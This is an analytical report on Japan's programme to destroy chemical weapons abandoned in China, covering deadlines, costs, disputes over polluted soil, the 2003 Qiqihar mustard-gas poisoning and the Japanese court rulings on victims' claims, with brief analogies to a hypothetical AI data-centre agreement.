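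Delegations of diplomats from the Executive Council have also made seven visits since 2013, the latest from 31 August to 5 September 2026, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026). On the latest visit, the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, went with the Council's chairperson and envoys from 12 other countries to Haerbaling, Dunhua and Hunchun, a city in Jilin where excavation is unfinished. In September 2022, another delegation, including American, Russian and German representatives, toured Haerbaling by video.

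These visits are more political than the inspections, and each government uses them to make a different point. Japan's 2023 paper emphasised that the delegations had recognised the staff's professionalism and the two countries' close cooperation. After the 2026 visit, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning said that the delegation had gained a deeper understanding of the harm done by the weapons and supported the OPCW in urging Japan to finish (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*, 2026). Mao also noted that the visit coincided with China's annual commemoration of victory over Japan.

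The Council hears the same disagreement in The Hague. At its March 2026 session, China and Japan submitted separate progress papers and gave separate briefings. Japan then made a further statement, and China exercised its right of reply. The Council restated both countries' duties in the Convention's words and urged Japan to make "the fullest possible effort". The Council has kept both governments reporting to it, but it has not settled who is to blame for the delays.

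### What Japan pays for, and who checks the money

Japan pays for the roads, buildings and plants, and for running them. Haerbaling was far from any existing road, so Japan had to build an access road, which it finished in October 2002, before large-scale excavation could begin. It also pays for air monitoring there and for a facility to treat the hazardous waste from the work.

A large share of the money pays for work in China that Japan asks the Chinese side to do. In fiscal year 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office had 26 contracts in Japan, worth 33.5 billion yen, and 57 for work requested from China, worth 28.5 billion yen, or about 46 per cent of the total. The Convention's two duties overlap in practice, because Japan pays for much of the help that China provides. Under a similar rule for data centres, the host state would probably also ask to be paid for its help.

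Fraud in Japan disrupted the programme around 2008. The main contractor, the Abandoned Chemical Weapons Disposal Corporation, misappropriated about 100 million yen of public money and had to close, according to Time's *Japan's China Weapons Cleanup Hits a Snag*. Critics blamed the government's poor oversight of the company. The sum was small compared with the 62 billion yen in contracts for 2025, but the closure left the programme without a main contractor, and the government had not invited bids for a replacement. China could not solve that problem because its power to stop the work did not include any power to choose or supervise a Japanese contractor.

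Prosecutors also charged Shota Morita, a former president of the large Tokyo consultancy Pacific Consultants International (PCI), with making PCI pay around 120 million yen after forcing a failing company to take part in the weapons project. The Tokyo District Court rejected this charge in September 2009 because it considered the business decision reasonable. It convicted Morita only of evading about 80 million yen in corporate taxes (The Japan Times, *Former PCI chief found guilty of tax evasion walks*, 2009). By then, courts had convicted six other people over frauds involving PCI and state-funded projects. A separate bribery case against PCI executives concerned a road project in Vietnam (The Japan Times, *ODA and bribery*, 2008).

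Several bodies now check the spending, including Japan's Board of Audit, two Cabinet Office committees on contracts and a panel of outside experts, but competition for contracts has remained weak. In a public review in 2016, all six outside reviewers asked for partial changes to the programme, and several criticised the number of contracts with a single bidder, according to the Cabinet Office. In 2025 the office awarded only 8 of its 16 new Japanese contracts by open competition and chose the other suppliers directly, saying the work did not allow for competition. The reviewers had asked for more competition only for contracts with Japanese firms, which suggests that they saw little chance of imposing it on the work in China.

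### The dispute over soil and water

In its 2023 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that leaking shells and broken gas canisters had seriously polluted soil and water, and that Japan must take responsibility. The ministry wanted the review conference to have the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board study the problem. A Chinese-language version of the Global Times article on the 2026 visit accused Japan of evading the question of polluted soil, and quoted a Chinese researcher who warned of arsenic in soil and water.

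The Convention's definition of destruction does not include soil that the shells have already polluted, and the later agreements do not clearly require Japan to clean it up. The memorandum's promise to prevent pollution applies to the destruction work, and the 2022 plan sets deadlines for destroying weapons but none for treating soil. Japan's 2023 paper covers the waste from its operations and the surrounding air, but does not mention the soil that was already polluted.

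This leaves an odd gap in responsibility for arsenic. When a plant destroys a shell filled with lewisite, Japan accepts that it must capture the resulting arsenic compounds. If the same shell rusted through years earlier, the two countries have no agreed plan for who must remove the arsenic from the ground. China has a strong practical argument that the arsenic came from the same Japanese weapon in both cases, but the narrower text supports Japan's position.

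## Haerbaling and the mobile plants: progress and missed deadlines

Japan destroyed none of its abandoned weapons in China until October 2010, more than three years after the Convention's original deadline. The work went quickly at first, at a plant in Nanjing, but then slowed for a decade and sped up again only in 2023. By the end of March 2026 crews had destroyed 149,378 weapons, about two-thirds of them at Haerbaling. Nearly all recent accounts of the delays come from Japan's Cabinet Office, which runs the programme, or from Chinese officials and state media. OPCW inspectors verify the number of weapons destroyed, so it is more reliable than either government's explanation of the delays.

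### The plants

At Haerbaling, Japan has built halls over the two burial pits. Workers inside lift out the shells by hand, one at a time, and clean off soil and rust. The shells go to one of two kinds of sealed steel chamber. In controlled detonation, a crew packs explosive around the shell and detonates it, and the blast and heat destroy the chemical agent. In heated detonation, the chamber is hot enough to set off the shell's own explosive and break down the agent.

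Destruction at Haerbaling began in December 2014 and was slow for the first eight years. Larger controlled-detonation chambers, made by Kobe Steel, began operating in October 2022. According to the Government of Japan, they have 12 times the capacity of the earlier chamber of the same type. The site destroyed 4,107 weapons in fiscal 2022 (Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March), 20,605 in fiscal 2023 and 30,757 in fiscal 2025. The Japanese Cabinet Office's timetable for 2026 schedules digging from April to January and destruction from April to December, with decontamination and maintenance in the remaining months.

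The mobile plants destroy weapons from the rest of the country. The Nanjing plant destroyed 35,681 between 2010 and 2012, still more than 70 per cent of the mobile plants' total. Plants at Shijiazhuang and Wuhan followed, destroying 2,567 and 264 weapons respectively, and one at Harbin destroyed 7,379 between 2019 and 2024. The equipment is less mobile than its name suggests. The Harbin chamber had already been used in Nanjing and Wuhan, but it went back to Japan for an overhaul before it was used in Harbin.

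A newer "high-mobility" plant, which Japan bought from the Swedish company Dynasafe, destroyed another 3,719 weapons at Wuhan in 2024 and 2025. It can take a whole container of blister agent, whereas workers using the older equipment had to divide the agent into small cans by hand and pack explosive around each one. The newer plant is due to move to Harbin in late 2026 and then to Taiyuan, in Shanxi province.

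Destroying a shell leaves scrap metal, liquid and ash. Some of this waste contains arsenic, which burning cannot remove. About 1,700 tons had built up by August 2025. Since August 2023, furnaces at Haerbaling have reduced the volume by evaporating liquids and burning packaging. Japan also sent about 20 tons from Nanjing to a disposal site in Germany as a trial, and its Cabinet Office is arranging similar shipments from Haerbaling, Wuhan and Taiyuan. Officials have not decided whether such shipments are affordable as a permanent solution.

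### China's count of four missed deadlines

Shen told the Executive Council in March 2026 that Japan had missed the deadline four times. The table compares each deadline with the results, using figures from Japan's Cabinet Office for the end of the nearest fiscal year.

| Deadline | Where it came from | What was due | Destroyed | Recovered but not destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2007 | The Convention | All abandoned weapons | 0 | All those recovered |
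| April 2012 | Five-year extension, approved July 2006 | All abandoned weapons | 35,203 | 11,986 |
| End of 2016 | Plan approved February 2012 | Work planned for the years to 2016 | 45,624 | 10,523 |
| End of 2022 | Plan approved March 2017 | Work planned for the years to 2022 | 65,894 | 32,399 |
| End of 2027 | Plan approved October 2022 | Everything at Haerbaling, and weapons elsewhere declared by the end of 2022 | 149,378 by March 2026 | 33,863 in March 2026 |

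China's count is correct if the end of each approved period is a deadline. Weapons remained on all four dates, and in 2012 crews had done little work on the pits at Haerbaling. But the OPCW approved a new date each time, so Japan was not clearly in breach. The March 2017 approval came more than two months after the previous period ended, apparently without consequence for Japan.

### The targets for 2027

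The 2022 plan sets separate targets, some with dates well before 2027. Several of those earlier dates had passed by June 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office reported to its panel of outside experts.

| Target in the 2022 plan | Due | State in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree a longer-term plan for digging at Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun | End of 2023 | Agreed in May 2026 |
| Finish destruction at Wuhan | End of 2024 | Finished in fiscal 2025 |
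| Choose a technology for Liaoyuan | End of 2024 | Chosen in December 2024 |
| Finish destruction at Xinzhou | End of 2025 | Never started; work moved to Taiyuan, with destruction due in 2027 |
| Finish digging at Mudanjiang, Yichun and Dunhua | End of 2025 | Still under way |
| Start destruction at Liaoyuan | Early 2026 | Trial of recovery equipment planned for 2026, full recovery from 2027 |
| Finish weapons stored in Heilongjiang province | End of 2027 | A few dozen left; plant due to start in late 2026 |
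| Finish Haerbaling | End of 2027 | On schedule |

The failures vary widely in size. At Wuhan, crews had destroyed all but one of the 3,719 weapons by March 2025. Xinzhou failed completely, but the replacement site at Taiyuan has only 341 weapons to deal with. The Harbin site has 56 items left from the whole north-east, including 47 containers of blister agent. The Cabinet Office's progress report omits another target. The plan published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for Japan to check suspected weapons already in Chinese storehouses and destroy any confirmed ones by the end of 2025.

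Liaoyuan, in Jilin province, is a more serious case. In the early 1970s someone mixed 74 tons of chemical agent with lime and put the mixture in two underground tanks. Japan declared the contents as its own in 2011. The plan is to scoop out the mixture by remote control and take it to Haerbaling. Officials cannot say when they will finish because they do not know exactly how much the tanks hold, and the 2022 plan sets no end date.

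Haerbaling is the most important site, and Japan will probably meet its target of finishing there by November 2027. In August 2025 officials told the expert panel that about 56,000 weapons were still buried at the site, an estimate that seems to date from the end of March 2025. Crews dug up 27,369 over the 12 months after that March, which would leave about 29,000 in the ground. Another 16,056 weapons from the pits were in storage in March 2026, so the plant has to destroy roughly 45,000 by the target date. At its fiscal 2025 pace, it could destroy about 60,000 in two seasons.

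That calculation depends on Japan's own estimate of what the pits contain. If the pits held 300,000 weapons, the lower end of the range declared to the OPCW, digging at the record pace would take another seven years. But the officials said they kept updating their estimate to reflect the density of the shells they were finding. The panel's chair said in June 2026 that completion had been a guess a year earlier but now looked close to certain.

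Work will remain at other sites after Haerbaling is finished, and weapons found elsewhere since the start of 2023 have no deadline. Crews began digging at Guangzhou, in the far south, only in January 2026, after surveyors had found dozens of vertical shafts filled with mixed munitions. The search area at Shangzhi covers roughly four square kilometres, and officials expect the metal detection alone to take a very long time. They have considered using drones, but doubt that a sensor light enough for a drone could tell a shell from scrap metal.

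### Why the percentage destroyed is misleading

By April 2023 the two governments had declared 98,293 weapons, and Japan had destroyed 65,894 of them, or 67 per cent. By 31 January 2026 they had declared 174,417, and Japan had destroyed 149,378, or 86 per cent, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Japan destroyed 83,484 weapons in less than three years, but the declared backlog fell only from 32,399 to 25,039 because the number declared rose by 76,124.

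Two months later, at the end of March 2026, 183,241 weapons had been recovered and 33,863 of them were awaiting destruction, a larger backlog than in April 2023. The number destroyed had not changed, so the share destroyed fell from 86 to 82 per cent. The backlog grew because the plant stops in winter, while the count of recovered weapons was updated to include those dug up during the season.

Of the 84,948 weapons recovered between April 2023 and March 2026, 61,895 came from Haerbaling, where both governments had always known that shells lay buried. The shells were counted only once they were dug up, so the backlog in the annual figures depends as much on the pace of digging as on destruction.

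| Fiscal year | Recovered | Destroyed | Backlog at year end | Spending (billion yen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 12,001 | 5,079 | 26,004 | 34.3 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 26,004 | 31.3 |
| 2021 | 6,131 | 2,332 | 29,803 | 44.1 |
| 2022 | 8,457 | 5,861 | 32,399 | 49.9 |
| 2023 | 17,348 | 22,261 | 27,486 | 44.5 |
| 2024 | 38,030 | 30,465 | 35,051 | 49.3 |
| 2025 | 29,570 | 30,758 | 33,863 | 58.1 |

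The share of declared weapons destroyed therefore measures how well the plants keep up with excavation, and is a poor guide to how much work is left. In March 2012 the share was 75 per cent, although almost everything at Haerbaling was still in the ground. Japan could reach 100 per cent fairly quickly by not digging anywhere else, which would be the worst outcome for people living near the undiscovered shells.

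Estimating what is buried, stored and destroyed at each site is a better measure of progress than counting items. For Haerbaling, Japan's estimates imply a total of about 129,000 weapons, of which it had destroyed 84,107, or 65 per cent, by March 2026. Nobody can calculate this percentage for China as a whole because the total is unknown. Counting items also treats a small canister the same as a large container, and it is of little use for 74 tons of agent in two tanks.

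### What the work has cost

Japan had spent about €3.1 billion by the end of fiscal 2021 and budgeted a further €488 million for fiscal 2022. The Cabinet Office puts total spending from 1999 to the end of fiscal 2025 at about 586.6 billion yen. That is about 3.9 million yen for each of the 149,378 weapons destroyed, or roughly €31,000 at the exchange rate implied by the 2022 budget.

The cost per weapon has fallen steeply. It averaged about €52,000 up to March 2022. In fiscal 2025, Japan spent 1.9 million yen per weapon destroyed, less than half the overall average, because it had already paid for most of the roads, halls and chambers. Besides destruction itself, these figures include digging, transport, waste treatment and preparations for sites where destruction has not started. They leave out whatever Japan will eventually pay to dispose of the stored waste. The overall average also combines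 yen from 27 different years without adjusting for inflation.

Much of the cost does not depend on how many weapons the plants destroy. In fiscal 2020, when the pandemic stopped all digging and destruction, Japan still spent 31.3 billion yen.

The Chinese delegation in The Hague said in November 2026 that Japan had cut the programme's budget by 22 per cent from 2025 while its defence budget kept rising, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave no amounts in yen. The programme's budget did fall earlier, from about 62 billion yen in fiscal 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's budget tables, to 48.2 billion in fiscal 2024.

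However, budgets are a poor guide to what Japan does. It spent only 58 per cent of the budget in fiscal 2020 and 81 per cent in fiscal 2022, according to a Cabinet Office spending review. For fiscal 2025 the Cabinet Office appears to have requested 50.4 billion yen, but it spent 58.1 billion, the most in any year. Shen's complaint in March 2026 that Japan's inputs "continue to decline" does not fit that figure or the record number of weapons destroyed in the same year. A 22 per cent cut in 2026 might slow the opening of new sites, but it would not necessarily slow work at Haerbaling, where the expensive equipment is already running.

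### Which explanations hold up

Japan's 2023 paper attributes the missed deadlines to the condition of the shells, the northern winters, the pandemic and the difficulty of finding wartime records. China blames low investment, inaccurate information on burial sites and a lack of commitment, which Shen traced to Japan's attitude to its history.

The pandemic halted the programme for all of fiscal 2020 and left the Harbin plant idle for two years. It can explain part of the failure to finish by 2022, but not the missed deadlines of 2007, 2012 and 2016.

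Corrosion and winter make the work slow and dangerous. On 26 May 2026 agent leaked from a corroded shell at Haerbaling and injured a worker. Officials think that a trace too small for the detectors reached the worker's skin as the protective suit came off. The accident also refutes a claim, which China's defence ministry attributes to the Japanese right, that the weapons have become harmless with age. But corrosion and winter were no less of a problem in fiscal 2025, when the plants destroyed six times as many weapons as in fiscal 2019, mainly because they had larger chambers.

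This gives China a good argument about the earlier years. In the 11 fiscal years from 2012 to 2022, Japan destroyed 30,691 weapons, slightly fewer than in fiscal 2025 alone. Haerbaling's chambers could not keep up even with slow digging. By March 2020, crews there had recovered 24,699 weapons, and the plant had destroyed 17,361, some of which came from other sites. Larger chambers would have helped years before they arrived. Japan was slow to buy enough capacity, though it was not underfunding the programme by then. It spent about 330 billion yen over those 11 years. Before fiscal 2008, it had destroyed no weapons and had never spent more than 8.2 billion yen in a year.

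Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this was due to weak will, caution or bad planning. Japan does not seem to have been indifferent, since it had installed the larger chambers in 2021, before the current plan existed.

China's complaint about information is weaker for Haerbaling than for the scattered sites, because Chinese officials built the Haerbaling pits themselves after the war. Even for the scattered sites, army archives from 1945 would contain no record of the tanks that were filled at Liaoyuan in the 1970s.

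Some Japanese experts direct the same complaint at China. At the June 2026 meeting, a panel member who had run the programme from 2017 to 2019 said that China probably knew where weapons were buried and had been reluctant to share the information when asked, according to minutes published by Japan's Cabinet Office. He offered no evidence for this belief. The programme's current officials said in 2025 that neither country had enough information.

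### Delays that come from dividing the work

Some delays would have happened under any treaty, because a single government doing the whole job would still have faced rust, frozen ground and a pandemic, and might also have bought its chambers too late. Other delays happened because neither government could act without the other.

Xinzhou is the clearest example. Japan had a plant ready to move there and money to run it, but only China could provide the land. The two sides agreed on a site that China had offered, but in 2024 China told Japan that it was no longer available. The search for another took until fiscal 2025. At Liaoyuan, a Chinese review of the leased land held up preparations, and in August 2025 Japanese officials expected a long delay to the start of recovery. They also said that contracts with the Chinese side were taking much longer to conclude, apparently because China had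 tightened its own financial controls. These accounts all come from the Japanese side, in Cabinet Office minutes, but they are specific, and the officials were not especially hostile. They told the panel that China was looking seriously for places where the work could go ahead.

The 2022 plan made such delays easy, because almost all its deadlines are for Japan. China is to provide "appropriate cooperation", but the plan sets no date for it to hand over a site or approve a lease. When land is late, it is therefore Japan that misses a deadline. The plan lets the two governments seek a new schedule for a delay that neither side caused, but one side has obviously caused a land delay, so asking for more time could start an argument about blame. The plan could easily have set a deadline for China to provide each site.

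Japan has also slowed the work. Its government contracts normally last one year, so that parliament keeps control of spending. One panel member called the resulting inefficiency a cost of democracy. Negotiating each year's contracts with China takes longer and longer, which probably uses up part of an already short working season.

More worryingly, the open-ended bill gives Japan a financial reason not to look for new sites, since each one adds to its costs. At the August 2025 meeting, a panel member suggested asking China for a last nationwide survey while a few people who remembered 1945 were still alive. The survey would have been cheap and might have found shells before farmers or builders did. Officials doubted that it would turn up much and said Japan would have to be very careful, given how broadly the Convention holds the abandoning state responsible.

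China's incentives are mixed. A Japanese auditor on the panel noticed high fees and administrative charges in Japan's contracts with the Chinese side, and suspected that the programme continued through bad political times because China benefited from it. But the shells are under China's own fields and rivers, which gives it a reason to finish the work. At Yichun, the Chinese side brought in 32 amphibious excavators from around the country and has been digging without Japanese staff present. This speeds up the work, which a state trying to prolong the payments is unlikely to do. Japanese officials said China was open to doing more of this.

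The weapons at Jiamusi lie in the bed of the Songhua River. Divers have to clear a line of riverbed so that Chinese contractors can drive in a watertight wall and crews can dig behind it. The work that Japan requested from China for local excavations cost 10.5 billion yen in one year, and Jiamusi accounted for the largest share. Japan cannot decide that the remaining shells are too expensive to recover, because its duty under the Convention has no ceiling on cost.

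The effect of having no penalty is harder to judge. Japan missed four deadlines and received a new one each time. A fine might have made Japan buy larger chambers sooner, but it might also have made Japan dispute more shells or refuse to sign any plan with a firm date. The existing pressure is political, and it has had some effect. Officials now plan the season at Haerbaling backwards from the end of 2027, and they destroy those weapons before others that have no deadline. Deadlines seem to work when they apply to a specific place and a plant that already exists.

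### The dispute in late 2026

Relations between the two governments deteriorated sharply in November 2025, and in March 2026 Shen attacked the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan in a speech that also discussed the chemical weapons. The work continued, however. Officials told the panel in June that the two sides still argued over practical matters but then proceeded with them, and crews started work at Guangzhou and Ji'an while relations were at their worst.

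China has nevertheless stepped up its campaign. On 25 November 2026, during the annual conference of the Convention's members, its delegation held an event in The Hague on the delays, and more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended. Shen called for more staff, technology and money, and repeated China's demands about burial sites and polluted soil. Russia's representative supported China and called the clean-up a legal and moral obligation, not an act of charity. Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, was more neutral, calling it a difficult task "but one that must be accomplished". The next day a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson accused Japan of using pretexts to delay, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

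Concern about the pace extends beyond China's close partners. In November 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement called progress "less than expected", according to *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons*. The OPCW has avoided assigning blame, although its previous Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Council in March 2026 that nobody should say the period of destruction was over while weapons remained in China.

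Japan says it is doing what the plan requires. Hayato Suzuki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, described finishing Haerbaling in 2027 as the programme's great goal. At the same meeting, officials acknowledged that they could not foresee an end to the whole programme. They expect to continue after 2027 on a scale that depends on what crews find, and to review the work in stages.

Several panel members wanted to change the terms. One asked negotiators to allow for more uncertainty in the next plan, so that others could not blame Japan for delays that arose in China. Another proposed that China take over all the digging and that Japan consider destroying some weapons at home. Officials replied that the Convention made Japan responsible for recovery and destruction, and that they preferred to shift tasks gradually by agreement on site. Kazuko Kojima, a professor at Keio University, thought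 Japan was also losing the argument abroad because it published too little in other languages.

China warns that Japan is about to miss a fifth deadline. Both governments will probably be able to claim they were right. If Haerbaling is empty by the end of 2027, Japan will have met the largest target it accepted in 2022. China will still be able to cite the tanks at Liaoyuan, the riverbed at Jiamusi and the fields at Shangzhi, where the work will need a new plan.

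## The Qiqihar poisoning of 2003 and the question of liability

On 4 August 2003, workers digging a car park for a new housing estate in Qiqihar, in Heilongjiang province, unearthed five metal drums of mustard gas that the Japanese army had left there in 1945. The workers did not know what was in the drums and sold them for scrap, according to Sixth Tone's *Ghosts from the shells*. The gas killed one man and injured 43 other people. Japan paid China 300 million yen within three months, but Japanese courts later rejected all the victims' claims.

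### How the poison spread

The legal scholar Kunihiko Yoshida interviewed survivors in Qiqihar in 2016. Yoshida (2017), in *中国での毒ガス兵器遺棄を巡る戦後補償問題* ("Post-war Compensation for Poison-Gas Weapons Abandoned in China"), describes two ways the poison reached people. The drums went to a scrapyard, where a dealer named Li Guizhen scooped out the liquid. He died in hospital on 21 August. Trucks also carried soil soaked with the agent to a school playground, and a ten-year-old girl was playing in it about three hours after the drums were dug up.

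Other residents bought the soil for their gardens. A load reached a village six kilometres away on 11 August. It poisoned one buyer, Yang Shumao, as he levelled it that night, and another, Yu Jingzhi, on 17 August. China had complained to the Japanese embassy on 8 August, so its officials knew about the gas before that load was delivered. Japan was to blame for the drums, but by then only the Chinese authorities could have stopped the soil from being distributed.

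The late exposures may explain why early reports counted 36 victims and later ones 44. Many of them remained ill. Yang and the girl, by then a young mother, told Yoshida of lasting weakness, and of victims who had moved and changed their names to escape discrimination. Yu coughed throughout the interview and had to leave after an hour.

### Three hundred million yen

Japan responded quickly, sending a survey team on 9 August, then six experts to seal the drums and seven medical specialists. After Li's death it offered condolences, and Yasuo Fukuda, the chief cabinet secretary, acknowledged Japan's "responsibility" (Przystup, *Bridges to the Future, Reflections on the Past*, 2003). In early September the Japanese press reported an offer of 100 million yen. Japanese officials called it "sympathy money", according to RFA's *JAPAN WILL COMPENSATE CHINESE GAS VICTIMS* (2003).

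China wanted more, and the victims' families hired lawyers. Fukuda repeated Japan's argument that China had waived such claims in the 1972 joint communiqué. He also thought the Chinese government bore some responsibility, and suspected it had known something about the weapons. He had a point about this site, which Yoshida describes as a Japanese ammunition depot that the Chinese army later also used as a depot.

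The two governments settled on 19 October, the day before their leaders met in Bangkok. According to Przystup (2004), in *Cross Currents*, Japan tripled the sum and China agreed to accept it as "cooperation" funds instead of "compensation". The Japanese foreign ministry's spokesman, Hatsuhisa Takashima, told the American broadcaster VOA that there was no longer any legal right to claim damages. He described the money as a necessary payment for handling the case and said China could choose to spend it on cleaning up or on medical bills.

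Japan did not label the 300 million yen as compensation, which let it pay without admitting a legal debt that thousands of other people might claim. China's Xinhua news agency still called the money compensation in *Japan to pay China 300m yen for Qiqihar incident* (2003).

The victims had no say in how China divided the payment. Survivors told Yoshida that most of them received about 170,000 yuan in cash, plus somewhat over 100,000 yuan for medical bills, and that 1 million yuan was paid for a death. Li's family had asked Japan for 2.4 million, according to the Taipei Times (2003). One survivor, Niu Haiying, put her share at 330,000 yuan in China Daily's *Victims still suffer from chemical weapon left by Japan* (2012). If all 43 survivors received that much, victims got about 15 million yuan of the payment, which was worth some 22.6 million at the time. The rest may have gone to the clean-up.

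### One award in twelve rulings

Chinese victims and relatives brought four lawsuits against the Japanese government over abandoned weapons. The plaintiffs won one of the twelve rulings, all of which Yoshida summarises in the second part of his study.

| Incidents | Tokyo District Court | Tokyo High Court | Supreme Court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiamusi 1974, Mudanjiang 1982, Shuangcheng 1995 | 29 September 2003: awarded 190 million yen | 18 July 2007: reversed the award | 26 May 2009: refused to hear the appeal |
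| Four incidents in Heilongjiang, 1950 to 1987 | 15 May 2003: dismissed the claim | 13 March 2007: upheld the dismissal | 26 May 2009: refused to hear the appeal |
| Qiqihar 2003 | 24 May 2010: dismissed the claim | 21 September 2012: upheld the dismissal | 28 October 2014: refused to hear the appeal |
| Dunhua 2004 | 16 April 2012: dismissed the claim | 26 November 2013: upheld the dismissal | 28 October 2014: refused to hear the appeal |

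The same court issued the first two rulings within five months and reached opposite conclusions. In May 2003 Judge Takashi Saito heard a claim by five plaintiffs for 80 million yen. He called the dumping of the weapons "extremely illegal" and thought the government could have foreseen that people would handle them, according to the Asahi Shimbun (2003). But he found that Japan had no duty to collect the weapons because it had no sovereignty in China after 1945. Japan could have asked China to collect them, but China dealt with the weapons through its own administration until 1990 and might have declined. Saito therefore could not find that a warning would have prevented the injuries.

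In September Judge Yoshihiro Katayama agreed that Japan could not dig in China, but he found that it still had a duty to act under general principles of justice. This duty applied if the danger to life was grave and imminent, the government could foresee it, and action could have averted it. Japan could have questioned its former soldiers, passed the results to China and offered to help with recovery, leaving the rest to Chinese officials. He considered it illegal that Japan had failed to do this after the two countries restored relations in 1972. He awarded 190 million yen, about $1.7 million, to 13 plaintiffs, of whom seven were survivors and six were relatives of three people who had died.

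Katayama also objected that if Japan owed nothing because it did not know where the weapons were, an army could escape liability by hiding its weapons in as many places as possible and burning the records. He rejected Japan's argument that the 20-year limit on lawsuits had expired for the 1974 accident, because applying the limit would offend justice.

The government appealed on 3 October, in the middle of the Qiqihar negotiations, and cited the discrepancy between the two rulings.

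### The waiver of 1972

Katayama had rejected the argument that the joint communiqué barred the claims. But on 27 April 2007 the Supreme Court decided, in a wartime forced labour lawsuit, that Chinese people had lost the right "to judicially claim war compensation" under the communiqué, as Kyodo News' *Top court* (2007) reported. Japan's government could still pay voluntarily, as it had in 2003.

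This might have ended the gas lawsuits at once, but in Yoshida's account the later rulings rest on other grounds, so it seems undecided whether the waiver covers a child poisoned in 2003. Japan can argue that such injuries result from what its army did in 1945. Katayama's approach seems more convincing, because the wrong he identified was a failure to warn after 1972, and China could hardly have waived a claim for something that had not yet happened.

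### Why the other courts refused

The Tokyo High Court reversed his award on 18 July 2007 over causation. Judge Katsumi Kobayashi held that Japan could not have prevented the accidents even by giving China information about the weapons, according to The Japan Times' *Chinese hurt by abandoned arms lose redress on appeal* (2007). The army had spread its gas widely and nobody had identified the burial sites. Better information would have made accidents less likely in general, but the court required a high probability that it would have prevented these particular ones. Another panel had reasoned similarly in March and added that Japan could not properly search another country.

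By the time of the Qiqihar poisoning, Japanese teams were already excavating elsewhere in the province under the 1999 memorandum, so Japan had less reason to rely on sovereignty as a defence. Forty-eight plaintiffs sued in January 2007 for about 1.4 billion yen. In 2010 the District Court accepted that the danger was foreseeable and that a search limited to the area around Qiqihar's airfield might have found the drums. But it dismissed the claim because Japan could not have searched everywhere by 2003 and the plaintiffs had not shown that Qiqihar should have come first.

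The High Court went further in 2012, ruling that Japan could not have foreseen the danger at that spot. It accepted that chemical weapons might lie under former military sites, but held that the drums were not found at one of Unit 516's own facilities. Yoshida describes the site as the unit's ammunition depot. If he is right, the court's distinction is weak, because a chemical warfare unit's depot is an obvious place to search for chemical weapons.

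The Dunhua case concerned two boys who found a rusty shell in a stream in July 2004 and were still suffering from ulcers and breathing problems eight years later. They sought 33 million yen each. The District Court treated the clean-up under the Convention as a matter of government discretion, and asked only whether Japan was running it in a markedly unreasonable way, given the limits of money, technology and diplomacy. It decided that Japan was not, and dismissed the claims. The High Court upheld the dismissal because Japan could not have foreseen that a weapon lay there.

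This use of the Convention is troubling. Japan owed China a duty to destroy the weapons, and the court treated a programme for doing so as a reason to deny the boys damages. A court may be right to let governments decide which site to clear first, but that does not explain why people living near the sites left until later should go uncompensated if the weapons injure them.

Yoshida objects that Japanese courts are far less strict in medical cases, where a general risk can be enough and patients have sometimes won damages for a lost chance of survival. He also thinks Japan would have known much more if it had questioned its soldiers while most were still alive, though he concedes a search may have been impossible during the Cultural Revolution. His argument is strongest for Qiqihar, where the District Court itself thought a local search could have worked. It is weaker for the stream at Dunhua,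 since nothing in the rulings suggests that any Japanese record would have led to that shell.

### The accident of May 2026

A leak at Haerbaling on 26 May 2026 injured two Japanese workers. Unlike the builders in Qiqihar, they knew what they were handling. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said a damaged shell had contaminated their arms. Chinese staff treated them on the spot and took them to hospital, and they returned to Japan three days later, according to *中方回应2名日本人处理日遗化武受伤* (2026) ("China Responds to Injury of Two Japanese Handling Abandoned Chemical Weapons"). Central News Agency's *Two Japanese Injured Handling Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (2026) adds that their lives were never in danger.

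Fast treatment probably limited the harm. Japan is responsible for its workers' safety, but those workers depend on Chinese medical help in an emergency. The Chinese magazine Caixin (2026) reported that China had repeatedly asked Japan in recent years to pay attention to safety. A shared site needs an agreed emergency plan as well as a rule about who is in charge, and the medical response at Haerbaling seems to have worked.

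The memorandum's compensation clause, which covers only accidents during destruction, may not even apply to the two men, because the shell leaked during excavation.

### No claim against either state

China's figure of more than 2,000 casualties since 1945 comes from what its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls incomplete statistics. Some news reports, including VOA's, have misreported it as 2,000 deaths, but Global Times says it combines the poisoned, the injured and the dead. The figure was already in use in 2003 and has not changed since, despite later accidents such as the one that injured three people in Guangzhou in 2005 and the one involving the boys at Dunhua (The Japan Times Weekly, 2005). The figure is therefore best read as a rough minimum. The four lawsuits had about 70 plaintiffs in total, so most victims never went to court.

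The Convention gives an injured person no claim against Japan for leaving the weapons or against China for failing to find them or fence them off. The victims therefore had to rely on ordinary Japanese law, under which Japan's lack of control over Chinese territory counted in its favour.

The victims could not count on support in China either. Li Guoqiang, a hospital doctor and a plaintiff in the second lawsuit, inhaled mustard gas in 1987 when he opened a can that a local company had asked him to identify. He told Yoshida that his superior had blocked his claim for work-injury insurance and that he had borrowed 210,000 yuan from relatives for medicine. A lawyer for the Qiqihar victims told China Daily that China's medical insurance did not cover most of them. Yoshida notes that Japan supports survivors of the American atomic bombs, including those in Korea, and asks why Beijing has not done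 more for the Chinese victims.

An AI agreement that divided duties only between governments would have the same gap. People harmed by a system trained in a foreign-owned data centre could find each government blaming the other. The drafters would have to decide separately who compensates them, preferably without making victims prove which government could have prevented the harm.

Kobayashi came close to recommending this for the gas victims. In the ruling that took away their award, he added that the law could provide only limited help and that the government should devise a fair scheme for all of them. He wrote that it would be unjust to exclude people because their accidents happened before the Convention and the memorandum. Ten years later, Yoshida was still calling for such a scheme, with payment that did not require proof of fault.

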